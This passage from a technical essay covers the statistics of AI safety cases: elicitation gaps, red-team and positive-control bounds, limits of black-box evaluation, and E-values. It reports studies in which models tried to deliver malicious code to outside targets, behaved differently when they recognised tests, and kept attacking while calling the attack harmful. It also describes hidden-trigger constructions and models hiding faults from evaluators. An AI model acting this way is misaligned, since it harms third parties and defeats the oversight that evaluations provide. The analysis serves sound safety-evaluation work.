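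In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and its most common stated reason when it stopped short of doing so.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
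| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or recognition of the test explains the improvement.

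Manski's method can bound how often a model would attack if it did not recognise the test. Suppose a newer model never attacks during testing but recognises the test in 70% of runs. Nobody knows what it would have done in those runs without recognising the test, so they are like runs that nobody could grade. Its attack rate without recognition could be anywhere from 0% to 70%, a range that includes Mythos 5's 60%. An assessor can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much recognition changes behaviour, or can calculate how large that change would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

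OpenAI's models show the opposite trend, with attack rates rising from 0% to 7% to 32%, so newer models were not better behaved in general. The two models with a 0% rate in the table gave different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5.5 mostly said that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles and so might attack more often where the obstacles are smaller.

A test can overstate or understate risk when the model suspects it is being tested. The model may attack more readily if it thinks its target is simulated than it would attack a real person, or it may hold back if it thinks the test is about its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its software tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% could be too high. But a developer cannot call that figure conservative without knowing which kind of suspicion had the larger effect.

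Testers can't settle the matter by asking the model, either. In replays of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every replay they sampled. A safety case that relied on the model's answers would have been wrong about its actions.

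The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it said it could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed their behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measured how prone four models were to sabotage. They also measured how well the models could tell tests from deployment, which helps readers judge how far to rely on the sabotage results.

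### Assumptions that give an upper bound

To get an upper bound on ability, a developer has to assume a limit on the elicitation gap. One option is to use a margin of safety. The developer shows that the model fails even at tasks easier than the dangerous one, and assumes that better elicitation won't improve its performance enough for it to succeed at the dangerous task.

The margin has to be large. In the GPT-4 Turbo example, better tools multiplied the first-attempt success rate by about 14. If the same multiple applied to the 1% bound in the running example, the deployment rate could reach 14%. (A developer can't apply a multiple to an observed rate of zero, which is another reason to include easier tasks that the model sometimes completes.)

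Results on easier tasks can also be a poor guide to results on harder ones. Irregular's tests of individual hacking skills showed only modest differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, and stayed almost the same in evading detection. But on AISI's network, Sol never succeeded, while Astra succeeded in every completed run.

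If an attack needs 20 steps in a row and each succeeds 85% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack works 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it works 82% of the time. A developer might take the 4% figure for a wide safety margin, even though a gain of only 14 percentage points per step would make the attack usually succeed.

Barnett and Thiergart raise two further problems for developers who use a margin to forecast the abilities of future models. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so a model could cross it between two rounds of tests. Or there may be no gap, because a single advance produces both at once.

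#### Testers who are at least as good as attackers

Another assumption is that the testers draw out at least as much ability as any attacker will. In the formula above, this means g is zero or negative for every attacker in the safety case. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle for misuse, but they judged in 2024 that evaluations were not thorough enough to support it. Testers can have advantages the public lacks, including a version of the model with no safety training and the ability to retrain it.

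Those advantages depend on security. If someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it, attackers can retrain it too. The assumption is also easier to defend against amateurs than against a government with specialist staff. A well-resourced attacker may not bother with a model that adds little to what its own experts can do, but would have good reason to invest in one that offers new abilities or makes attacks much cheaper. A safety case should therefore specify which attackers its bound covers and how much time and money it assumes they have.

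This assumption does not help if the model itself is the attacker. A model pursuing its own goals might use abilities that no human knows how to elicit, so evaluators could miss them even if they were better at elicitation than every human user.

#### A red team at least as capable as the model

Control evaluations similarly assume that the red team is at least as skilled at attacking the safeguards as the deployed model. In the earlier control example, six successes in 200 independent attacks gave an upper bound of 5.8% on the red team's success rate. The deployed model's rate could be higher if the model is more skilled than the red team.

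A red team can make up for some lack of skill with advantages that the model would not have, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or many more attempts. But expert reviewers can miss weaknesses that a model finds, as happened with AISI's network. AISI built it with a security firm without deliberately leaving a way in, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, but the models still found routes in. Safeguards around a model are a different kind of defence, so this result doesn't show that current red teams are too weak to test them.

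A developer can compare the red team and the model on harmless tasks that need the same skills. If the model does better, that can be strong evidence against the assumption that the red team is at least as skilled. A worse result from the model can't confirm the assumption, because the model may be holding back. For the same reason, the earlier finding that only 1% of attacks planned by the model got through, compared with 3% of the red team's, supports the safety case only if the model was trying.

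### Positive controls

A developer can check whether a test would detect a dangerous model by running it on a positive control, a model known to have the capability or fault. If the test misses the capability or fault there, a clean result for another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

Kaur puts this into a formula with two detection rates. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign draws out the harm if the model is faulty, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the model is acceptable. (An acceptable model may still produce the harm occasionally.) After n independent campaigns without a success, the likelihood ratio is

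Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Its inverse, 1/Λ, is the probability of the clean result from an acceptable model divided by its probability from a faulty one. The table gives 1/Λ for the two red teams in Kaur's earlier example and for a third that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model.

| q₁ | q₀ | One clean campaign | Five clean campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 times as likely | 59,049 times as likely |
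| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 times as likely | 7.6 times as likely |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Equally likely | Equally likely |

The attack success rate against faulty models is the same in every row, so it does not distinguish the three teams. One clean campaign by the first team is stronger evidence than five clean campaigns by the second, whose occasional failures are mostly due to luck.

#### Estimating the two rates

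Positive controls can be used to estimate q₁. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build these control models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Estimating q₀ is harder, but an upper bound is enough, since a higher q₀ makes a clean result weaker evidence.

The estimates come from small samples. Suppose a red team catches nine of ten faulty models and gets harm from one of ten acceptable ones. The point estimates are 0.9 and 0.1, so a clean campaign appears to be nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from a faulty one. But the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bounds are a lower bound of 0.61 for q₁ and an upper bound of 0.39 for q₀. At those bounds, the clean campaign is only about 1.5 times as likely from an acceptable model, which is no better than for the second red team in the table. With 50 models of each kind and the same proportions, the clean campaign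 is about four times as likely at the bounds.

This calculation treats the control models as a random sample of the faulty models the developer might encounter. In practice, the developer makes the control models, often by training a fault into a copy of an existing model. An inserted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

#### Controls that do not adapt to tests

Kaur notes that the q₁ measured on the control models will be too high for the model under evaluation if that model behaves differently when it recognises a test and the controls do not. A clean result will then be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

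An extension of the formula shows how much less. Let h be the chance that a faulty model recognises the tests and behaves well in all of them. The probability of n clean campaigns from a faulty model is then

h + (1 − h)(1 − q₁)ⁿ

With q₁ at 0.9, q₀ at 0.1 and h at 0.5, one clean campaign is 1.6 times as likely from an acceptable model as from a faulty one. If no faulty model held back, it would be nine times as likely. For five clean campaigns, the ratios are 1.2 and 59,049. The evidence gets weaker with more campaigns because an acceptable model has a 10% chance of producing the harm in each one, so a long clean record starts to look more like that of a model avoiding detection.

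This decline would not occur if the red team never elicited harm from an acceptable model. Even then, clean results could be at most 1/h times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unacceptable one. If h is 0.5, they could be at most twice as likely, however many campaigns the team runs.

To address this, a developer can use control models built to hide their fault when they recognise a test. These controls give a more relevant q₁, but only for the kinds of hiding that their makers thought of. The developer no longer has to assume that the model does not hide, but must still assume that it hides no better than the controls.

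### What inputs and outputs cannot show

A black-box evaluation is one in which the evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* proves how badly such an evaluation can go wrong in the worst case. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless an input has some hidden feature. The feature occurs in at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of deployment inputs, and its presence changes the average harm by L. The evaluator draws m random test inputs and uses the results to estimate the deployment risk R. Then

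min over estimates R̂, max over the two models, of E|R̂ − R| ≥ (δL / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Whatever method the evaluator uses to turn the m results into an estimate, the estimate's average error will be at least the amount on the right for at least one of the two models. Statisticians call this a minimax lower bound because it applies even to the method with the smallest worst-case average error.

In the earlier example, the hidden feature appeared in 10% of real use and the model then succeeded half the time, so δL is five percentage points. If the feature occurs in one test input in 10,000, 300 tests have a 97% chance of including none. The average error is then at least 1.2 percentage points for one of the models, which is large when the tolerable rate is 2%.

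The bound holds because, if no test input has the feature, both models produce the same record and the evaluator has to give them the same estimate. An estimate of 0% is right for the safe model but five points too low for the unsafe one, and 2.5% is off by 2.5 points for either. About 30,000 tests would give a 95% chance of including the feature at least once.

The theorem limits single estimates, but an assessor can avoid the error by reporting a range. If the assessor can justify the five-point figure, "between 0% and 5%" is correct for both models. Without a limit on δ or L, the range runs from 0% to 100%.

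#### Evaluators who choose their tests

The paper's result is much weaker for an evaluator who chooses each test based on earlier answers. The lower bound on the error becomes (εL / 4)(1 − mε), or about a thousandth of a percentage point in the same example. In this proof, the feature is scattered at random among all possible inputs, so no strategy can find it more easily than chance. But the feature is on average just as rare in deployment, so it does little harm there.

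The paper uses cryptography to construct a large risk that even a clever evaluator cannot find. The deployment environment uses a secret key to mark every input, and the model misbehaves only when the input has a valid mark. An evaluator without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid mark with any feasible amount of computing. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the evaluator can generate valid marks.

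These are worst-case constructions, and according to the paper they do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. They rule out a guarantee that covers every possible model and rests on outputs alone. A developer can still argue that its own model is unlikely to contain such a switch, but it needs evidence other than outputs, such as how it trained the model or what happens inside the model.

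#### Looking inside the model

With access to the model's internal activity, an evaluator can build a probe, a small program that predicts from this activity whether the hidden feature is present. Probes make mistakes, but the evaluator can correct for them if their error rates are known. If the probe flags a share f of deployment inputs, the share that really has the feature is

p = (f − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

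If a probe flags 90% of inputs that have the feature and 5% of those that don't, and it flags 13.5% of inputs overall, then the feature is present in (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 10%, of all inputs.

The paper also uses the probe to estimate the full deployment risk, but its correction for the average harm with and without the feature is generally wrong when the probe is imperfect. With the probe above, if the model does harm on half of the inputs with the feature and on none of the others, the correction puts the harm rate with the feature at about 37% instead of 50%. An assessor can avoid this problem by bounding the risk. If the harm rate is at most 1% without the feature, and the assessor assumes that the model does harm on every input with it, the overall harm rate is at most p + (1 − p) × 1%, where p is the share of deployment inputs with the feature. To keep this within 2%, the developer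 has to show that p is no more than about 1%.

To use a probe, the evaluator needs a sample of real deployment inputs, which may not exist before release. The evaluator also has to estimate the probe's detection rate from positive controls, and the estimate will be too high if the feature is easier to detect in the controls than in the model under evaluation.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, found that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Järviniemi and colleagues counted only the suspicions that models wrote in their reasoning, so the true rate for Mythos 5 could be well above the 2% they found.

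## How strong a hidden error would have to be

An assessor often cannot measure how much error a hidden difference between testing and deployment introduces, but can calculate the smallest error that would overturn the safety conclusion, called the tipping value. Epidemiologists developed this kind of calculation in the 1950s, during the dispute over smoking and lung cancer.

### Smoking and lung cancer

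Hammond and Horn followed 187,783 men and found that smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might be harmless and that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how strongly such a gene would have to be linked to smoking to explain the difference in risk.

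Suppose that Fisher was right. A share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, and the cancer risk is r₁ with the gene and r₀ without it. The ratio between the two groups' cancer rates is then

[r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)p₁] / [r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)p₀]

If nobody gets cancer without the gene, r₀ is zero and the ratio is p₁/p₀. Any cancer among people without the gene makes the two groups more alike, so the ratio cannot exceed p₁/p₀. The gene would therefore have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If a tenth of non-smokers carried it, more than 100% of smokers would have to carry it, which is impossible. Schlesselman later added the condition that the gene would also have to multiply the risk of cancer by at least 10.73.

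Each of these Cornfield conditions covers one association and lets the other be as strong as it likes. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combined them. Let a be how many times more common the gene is among smokers, and b the number by which it multiplies the risk. The ratio becomes

[1 + (b − 1)a·p₀] / [1 + (b − 1)p₀]

This rises with p₀. But a·p₀ is the share of smokers with the gene and cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is largest when p₀ is 1/a and every smoker has the gene. Putting that value into the formula gives the bounding factor:

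B = ab / (a + b − 1)

A hidden factor with strengths a and b can create an apparent risk ratio of at most B. Ding and VanderWeele prove that this limit also holds for a hidden factor with many levels, or for several hidden factors together. In those cases, a is the largest frequency ratio for any level, and b is the ratio of the highest risk at any level to the lowest.

A gene that only just met both Cornfield conditions, with a and b both at 10.73, would have a bounding factor of 5.63. Smoking would still have to multiply the risk by at least 10.73/5.63, or 1.91. To explain away the whole association with two equally strong links, the gene would need a strength E for which E²/(2E − 1) equals the observed risk ratio, RR. Solving this gives

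E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, gave the name "E-value" to the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome to fully explain away an observed association. (The "e-values" of sequential testing are unrelated.) The E-value is 20.95 for smoking and lung cancer, and 3.41 for an observed risk ratio of 2. If the confounder's link to either the exposure or the outcome is weaker than the E-value, its link to the other has to be stronger.

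The measure has become routine in parts of epidemiology. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* presents it as one of two common statistics for judging robustness to hidden factors, and *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* calculates it for every association it reports.

### From explaining away harm to claiming safety

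A safety case usually claims that a harm is absent or rare, so the assessor has to ask what could push the upper bound past the tolerable limit. Epidemiologists, by contrast, usually start with an apparent effect and ask what could remove it.

VanderWeele and Ding cover a similar problem in an appendix. One study found that babies whose mothers took antidepressants during pregnancy had 1.06 times the usual risk of heart defects, which is close to no effect. To find how strong a hidden factor would have to be to hide a true ratio of 1.20, they divide 1.20 by 1.06 and apply the E-value formula to the result. A factor with risk ratios of about 1.5 for its links to both antidepressant use and heart defects would be enough. But the study's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.22, so it already included 1.20. An assessor who wanted to rule out a ratio of 1.20 would have to report a tipping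 value of 1, meaning that the true ratio could be 1.20 without any hidden factor.

VanderWeele and Ding warn that an E-value cannot prove that an effect is absent. Similarly, a large tipping value in a safety case shows that only a strong hidden factor could overturn the conclusion. The developer still has to argue that no such factor exists.

In the running example, the upper bound on the test success rate is about 1% and the tolerable rate is 2%, so the ratio is 2. A hidden factor could overturn the conclusion if it was about 3.4 times as common in deployment as in the tests and multiplied the success rate by about 3.4. Suppose the factor is outdated software on the target network. In the worst case, every network in deployment has it and 29% of the test networks do. The model could then succeed 2% of the time against outdated software and 0.59% of the time otherwise, which averages 1%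 in the tests and 2% in deployment.

VanderWeele and Ding designed their measure for observational studies of cause and effect. Applying it to the gap between testing and deployment requires assuming that the success rate is the same in both settings once the hidden factor is fixed. In the example, the model would have to succeed equally often against outdated software in a test and in real use. If the success rate could still be 20% higher in deployment with the factor fixed, the factor would only have to explain a ratio of 2/1.2, or 1.67, and the tipping value would fall from 3.4 to 2.7.

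The two links don't have to be equally strong. For a ratio of 2, any pair that satisfies b = 2(a − 1)/(a − 2) reaches the limit, as the table shows.

| Frequency in deployment ÷ frequency in tests (a) | Share of tests with the factor, in the worst case | Effect on success needed to reach 2% (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 50% or more | No finite effect is enough |
| 2.5 | 40% | 6-fold |
| 3.4 | 29% | 3.4-fold |
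| 5 | 20% | 2.7-fold |
| 10 | 10% | 2.25-fold |
| Unlimited | 0% | 2-fold |

The whole curve is more informative than its midpoint. A factor that is ten times as common in deployment needs only a 2.25-fold effect to matter, so a developer who reports only "3.4" may lead readers to think, wrongly, that anything weaker is harmless.

#### Using the upper bound, not the estimate

Developers have to calculate the tipping value from the confidence bound. The point estimate in the running example is 0%, and 2% divided by zero is infinite, so a developer who used the estimate would conclude that no hidden factor could matter. In the control example, if the tolerable rate is 10%, the tipping value is 6.1 from the 3% estimate but only 2.8 from the 5.8% upper bound.

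*Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) explains what a value calculated from a confidence limit guarantees. Applied here, the guarantee is that if developers repeated the whole procedure many times, at most 5% of the repetitions would have both true ratios below the calculated tipping value and a deployment rate over the limit.

That guarantee is only as reliable as the bound. In the running example, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same task raised the bound to 1.4% under the beta-binomial model, which lowers the tipping value to 2.2. If runs of the same task are perfectly correlated, the bound is 9.5%, which exceeds the limit even without a hidden factor.

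### Factors that the tests never include

Many differences between testing and deployment are all or nothing. If a better tool comes out after the tests, no test run had it and every user may have it. The frequency ratio a is then infinite, so the bounding factor equals b, and the tool only has to double the success rate to reach the limit, rather than multiply it by 3.4. For this kind of difference, the E-value formula makes the conclusion look more robust than it is.

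Test recognition is more common in tests than in deployment and may suppress success, so the relevant factor is its absence. If the model recognises a share q of the test runs and never believes that real use is a test, the absence of recognition is 1/(1 − q) times as common in deployment as in tests.

If the model recognises half of the runs, the 1% bound can at most double, to the 2% limit, even if recognition suppresses success completely. With 70% of the runs recognised, the conclusion fails if recognition cuts the success rate by a factor of 3.5, and complete suppression would allow a deployment rate of 3.3%. If the model recognises every run, halving its success rate is enough to reach the limit. If recognition suppresses success completely in that case, no finite tipping value can support the conclusion.

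The 3.3% figure is much lower than the 70% that Manski's method gave for a similar case in the last section, because that method assumed nothing about what the model would have done in the runs it recognised. Here the linking assumption treats the unrecognised runs as typical of deployment, so the bound is the same as if the testers had discarded the 210 recognised runs and used only the other 90. If the model is more likely to recognise a test when it could complete the task, those 90 runs tend to be ones where it had less chance of success, and 3.3% is too low.

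### More tests and the choice of scale

According to VanderWeele and Ding, researchers cannot make an E-value arbitrarily large by enlarging their study, because the strength of the association limits it. But a developer whose model never succeeds can raise the tipping value without limit by adding runs, because each run without a success lowers the upper bound.

The next table shows this for a tolerable rate of 2%. It also shows a second kind of tipping value, the number of percentage points that deployment would have to add to the test rate.

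| Clean, independent runs | Upper bound | Tipping value as a pair of risk ratios | Tipping value in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 1.99% | 1.07 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 40 | 1.9 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 400 | 1.99 |

Increasing the number of runs from 300 to 30,000 makes the conclusion look more than a hundred times as robust on the ratio scale, but it only doubles the tipping value on the additive scale. No number of runs can raise that value above two points.

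The right scale depends on how the hidden factor works. Users with slightly better prompts might multiply the model's small chance of success, in which case a lower test rate implies a lower deployment rate. But if the model has a skill that only an untested kind of request brings out, the success rate on those requests is unrelated to the test rate, as in the earlier example of a hidden feature that appeared only in real use.

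*A First Course in Causal Inference* says that this family of methods works best for yes-or-no outcomes measured as risk ratios. Capability tests have yes-or-no outcomes, but a developer who reports only the ratio after thousands of clean runs will give a misleading impression of safety. The developer can easily report the risk difference as well. The margin of roughly 20 points calculated earlier for restarted agent episodes is a tipping value on that additive scale.

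### The dispute over E-values

In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* (2019), Ioannidis, Tan and Blum object that an E-value rises almost linearly with the risk ratio and so adds no information to it. VanderWeele and colleagues accept this but think the conversion helps, because few people can do it in their heads. They compare two invented studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with confidence intervals that start at 1.04 and 1.12. Most readers would treat them alike, but the E-values for those lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49, and hidden factors with a strength of 1.49 are rarer.

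In a safety case, the conversion helps with factors that occur to some extent in both testing and deployment. If a factor is absent from the tests, the unconverted ratio is already the tipping value, and converting it would make it wrong.

#### Rare factors and combinations of factors

A more damaging criticism is that the bounding factor assumes the worst possible distribution of the hidden factor. In an invented example, users supply stolen passwords in 5% of deployment attempts and testers do so in 1% of runs, and having a password makes the model ten times as likely to succeed. Here a is 5 and b is 10, so the bounding factor is 3.6 and the 1% bound could become 3.6%. But the ratio reaches 3.6 only if users supply passwords in every deployment attempt. With the actual frequencies, the ratio is (1 + 9 × 0.05)/(1 + 9 × 0.01), or 1.33, and the deployment rate is at most 1.3%.

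VanderWeele and colleagues agree that the method is extremely conservative when the factor is known to be rare, and suggest not using it in that case. A developer who knows roughly how common the factor is in each setting should use those frequencies.

*Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) shows how much the parameters can differ from the actual error. Sjölander and Greenland used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether people who used certain painkillers before their diagnosis were more likely to develop a psychiatric disorder after it. They had data on 14 other characteristics, such as age and type of cancer, and assumed for the exercise that these were the only confounders, meaning factors related to both the painkillers and the disorders. They could then hide some of the 14 and calculate exactly how much error this caused.

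With all 14 characteristics hidden, the apparent risk ratio was 1.24 and the true one was 1.15, an error of about 7%. The E-value was 1.79. But the true strength of the hidden factors, as Ding and VanderWeele define it, was at least 9.93 for the link with painkillers and 261 for the link with psychiatric disorders. With those strengths, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.13 on the true ratio, which is almost useless. After Sjölander and Greenland controlled for the five most influential characteristics, the error was below 1%, but the lower bound was still only 0.70. It rose above 1 only after they had controlled for 11 of the 14.

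The strengths are so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of characteristics, even if hardly anyone has them. This reconciles two seemingly contradictory complaints. Ioannidis and colleagues worry that many weak hidden factors could together exceed a high E-value, giving researchers false confidence. Greenland had worried that a low E-value makes sound studies look fragile. Sjölander and Greenland conclude that both can happen, because the E-value does not depend on how the hidden factors are distributed.

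Tests of AI models differ from deployment in many ways at once, so a developer faces the same problem. Suppose there are four independent differences, such as better prompts and longer time limits, and each is 1.5 times as common in deployment and multiplies the chance of success by 1.5. Each difference alone can raise the rate by at most 12.5%, so all four can raise it by at most 60% (1.125⁴ ≈ 1.6). The deployment rate would then be at most 1.6%, which is within the limit. A developer who looked only at the most extreme combination of the four could wrongly conclude that they were enough to overturn the result, because that combination has a strength of 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, in both links, well above the tipping value of 3.4.

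VanderWeele and colleagues reply that researchers need only consider a simplified version of a hidden factor that removes nearly all of the error. In their example, a factor with unlimited levels has one infinite link and another of 55.6. Grouping it into five categories reduces the links to 2.17 and 1.55 and still brings the estimate within 1% of the truth. Sjölander and Greenland accept the mathematics but doubt that researchers can guess the strength of a simplified version of something they have never measured.

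The two sides also disagree about what to do when strong hidden factors are plausible. VanderWeele and colleagues say that if a fivefold effect is plausible, it may be time to look for better data. Sjölander and Greenland respond that even strengths of 5 or much more can occur with a small error, and that researchers should analyze the problem in more detail before giving up. An AI developer can follow both pieces of advice. It can estimate how common each difference is and calculate the combined effect, and if that is impossible, it can change the tests to include the differences it is worried about.

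#### Are the bounds as tight as they could be?

Sjölander (2020) shows in *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* that Ding and VanderWeele's bounds aren't always sharp, contrary to their claim. A bound is sharp if the true effect could lie exactly on it. In one counterexample, 90% of people are exposed, and the outcome occurs in 99% of the exposed and 90% of the unexposed, so the observed risk ratio is 1.1. For a hidden factor whose links to the exposure and the outcome are both 10, the bounding factor allows a true ratio as low as 0.21. Bounds that assume nothing about hidden factors, similar to Manski's, already rule out anything below 0.9.

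This has little effect on tipping values. Sjölander also proves that the E-value is never unnecessarily pessimistic, because a hidden factor of exactly that strength could always explain the association away. The outdated-software example illustrates this, since it reaches exactly 2%. An assessor who uses the bounding factor to calculate a range should still check the result against the simpler limits. For example, multiplying a 1% bound by 200 gives 200%, but a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

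#### Errors that the method leaves out

VanderWeele and Ding say that the E-value does not cover measurement error, selection bias or selective reporting. A safety case has equivalents of all three. The grading software may miss successes, testers may drop runs that crashed, and developers may publish only the most favourable evaluation.

The developer should correct for known errors before calculating the tipping value. In the running example, allowing for successes that the grading software misses raises the bound to about 1.1% and lowers the tipping value from 3.4 to 3.0. Counting 30 crashed runs as successes would raise the bound to 13%, and the conclusion would fail even without a hidden factor. Later work on E-values extends the bounds to several biases at once. Sjölander and Greenland suspect that this worsens the problem of extreme assumptions, since each bias adds its own worst case.

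#### How researchers have used them

Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, examined all 87 papers they could find up to the end of 2018 that reported E-values for new data. These papers contained 516 E-values. Only 14 papers concluded that hidden factors probably threatened a main result, and only 19 compared their E-values with the strength of factors known in their field.

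The size of the E-value seems to have had little influence on whether the researchers thought that hidden factors had affected the result. The median E-value was 1.88 where they thought hidden factors probably had, and 1.82 where they thought the opposite.

Blum and colleagues also matched 69 of these papers with papers from the same journals that reported no E-values. The effects in the two groups were of similar size. Of the papers without E-values, 52 did not mention hidden factors. Of those with E-values, 44 concluded that hidden factors were unlikely to affect their conclusions. Papers that published an E-value therefore often dismissed the problem, but the comparison cannot show that calculating the E-value caused this confidence, because researchers who expected a reassuring number may have been keener to calculate one. Blum and colleagues fear that easy software will make careless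 handling of hidden factors more common.

In their reply, *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) call it troubling that three quarters of the comparison papers did not address hidden factors. They accept that researchers misuse the measure. More than a third of the 87 papers gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence limit. They also suspect that researchers report E-values only when they are large, and to prevent this they want journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis.

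A developer writing a safety case has the same incentive, and a stronger commercial reason to give in to it. A regulator or reviewer could remove the choice by asking for every safety case to include a tipping value calculated from the upper bound.

### Comparing tipping values with measured effects

VanderWeele and Ding decline to set a cut-off for a large E-value. Whether a hidden factor of a given strength is plausible depends on the subject. VanderWeele and colleagues point out that an E-value of 2 is more reassuring in a study of deaths from all causes than in a study of suicide, because some known risk factors for suicide have risk ratios of 5 or 10.

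VanderWeele and Mathur recommend that researchers name the hidden factors they are worried about and explicitly compare the E-value with measured associations. The associations can come from earlier studies of the same factors or from the factors that the researchers did measure. In a study with many outcomes, a table might list the three strongest measured associations for each outcome.

A safety case can follow the same plan. In the running example, the obvious worry is elicitation. The table's benchmark is the 14-fold gain that better tools gave GPT-4 Turbo. One row bases its frequency of test recognition on the earlier figures of 26% for coding problems and under 1% for real conversations. The other frequencies are invented.

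| Hidden difference | Where it occurs | Effect needed to reach 2% | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tools | No tests, all deployment attempts | 2-fold increase | 14-fold |
| Better tools | No tests, 10% of deployment attempts | 11-fold increase | 14-fold |
| Better tools | No tests, 1% of deployment attempts | 101-fold increase | 14-fold |
| Test recognition | 26% of tests, 1% of deployment | Even complete suppression is not enough | Not needed |
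| Test recognition | 70% of tests, no deployment | 3.5-fold reduction under test | Unknown |
| Test recognition | All tests, no deployment | 2-fold reduction under test | Unknown |

If a tenth or more of deployment attempts use tools that give as large an improvement as those in the benchmark, the safety conclusion fails. If only 1% do, the average success rate stays within the limit, at about 1.1%, but the success rate of attackers who have the tools could be as high as 14%. A safety case meant to bound the most capable attacker's success rate has to use the first row, however few such attackers there are.

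The 14-fold figure comes from one model and one type of flaw, so it may be a poor guide to another model's gains on network attacks. A developer can measure its own comparison figures by taking easier tasks that the model sometimes completes and changing one thing at a time, such as the tools, the time limit or the number of attempts. These measurements need confidence limits too, and the developer should compare the tipping value with the upper limit. If better tools raise success from four runs in 100 to ten in 100, the estimated effect is 2.5-fold, but the 95% upper limit is roughly 6-fold.

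A developer could abuse the choice of benchmarks by comparing a tipping value of 3.4 with the effect of a minor prompt change and leaving out a tool that multiplied success by ten. Choosing the benchmarks before seeing the results and publishing the largest effects found both make this harder.

For test recognition, the developer still needs to know how much recognition reduces the model's success. The developer can estimate this roughly by comparing runs in which the model says it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't, but the two groups may contain different tasks, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Until the developer has a better measurement, the entry should stay "unknown". Under EFSA's rule on unquantified errors, the developer could not replace that entry with a judgment that a 3.5-fold reduction is implausible.

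## Worst-case priors

A tipping value does not give the probability that a safety conclusion is true, so an assessor who wants that probability has to use Bayesian inference. The assessor states a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible success rates before the test, and then updates it on the results. When a test finds no successes, the updated probability still depends heavily on the prior.

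### Clean tests and the choice of prior

In the running example, a model with a true success rate of 0.01% would fail all 300 runs 97% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. Observing 300 failures therefore does little to distinguish the two rates, and an assessor who thought one ten times as likely as the other before the test will think much the same afterwards.

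There are several neutral priors, so choosing a neutral one doesn't solve the problem. A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight near 0% and 100%. After 300 clean, independent runs, the uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the rate is at most 1%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 99%. For a rate of at most 0.1%, the uniform prior gives 26% and the Jeffreys prior gives 56%.

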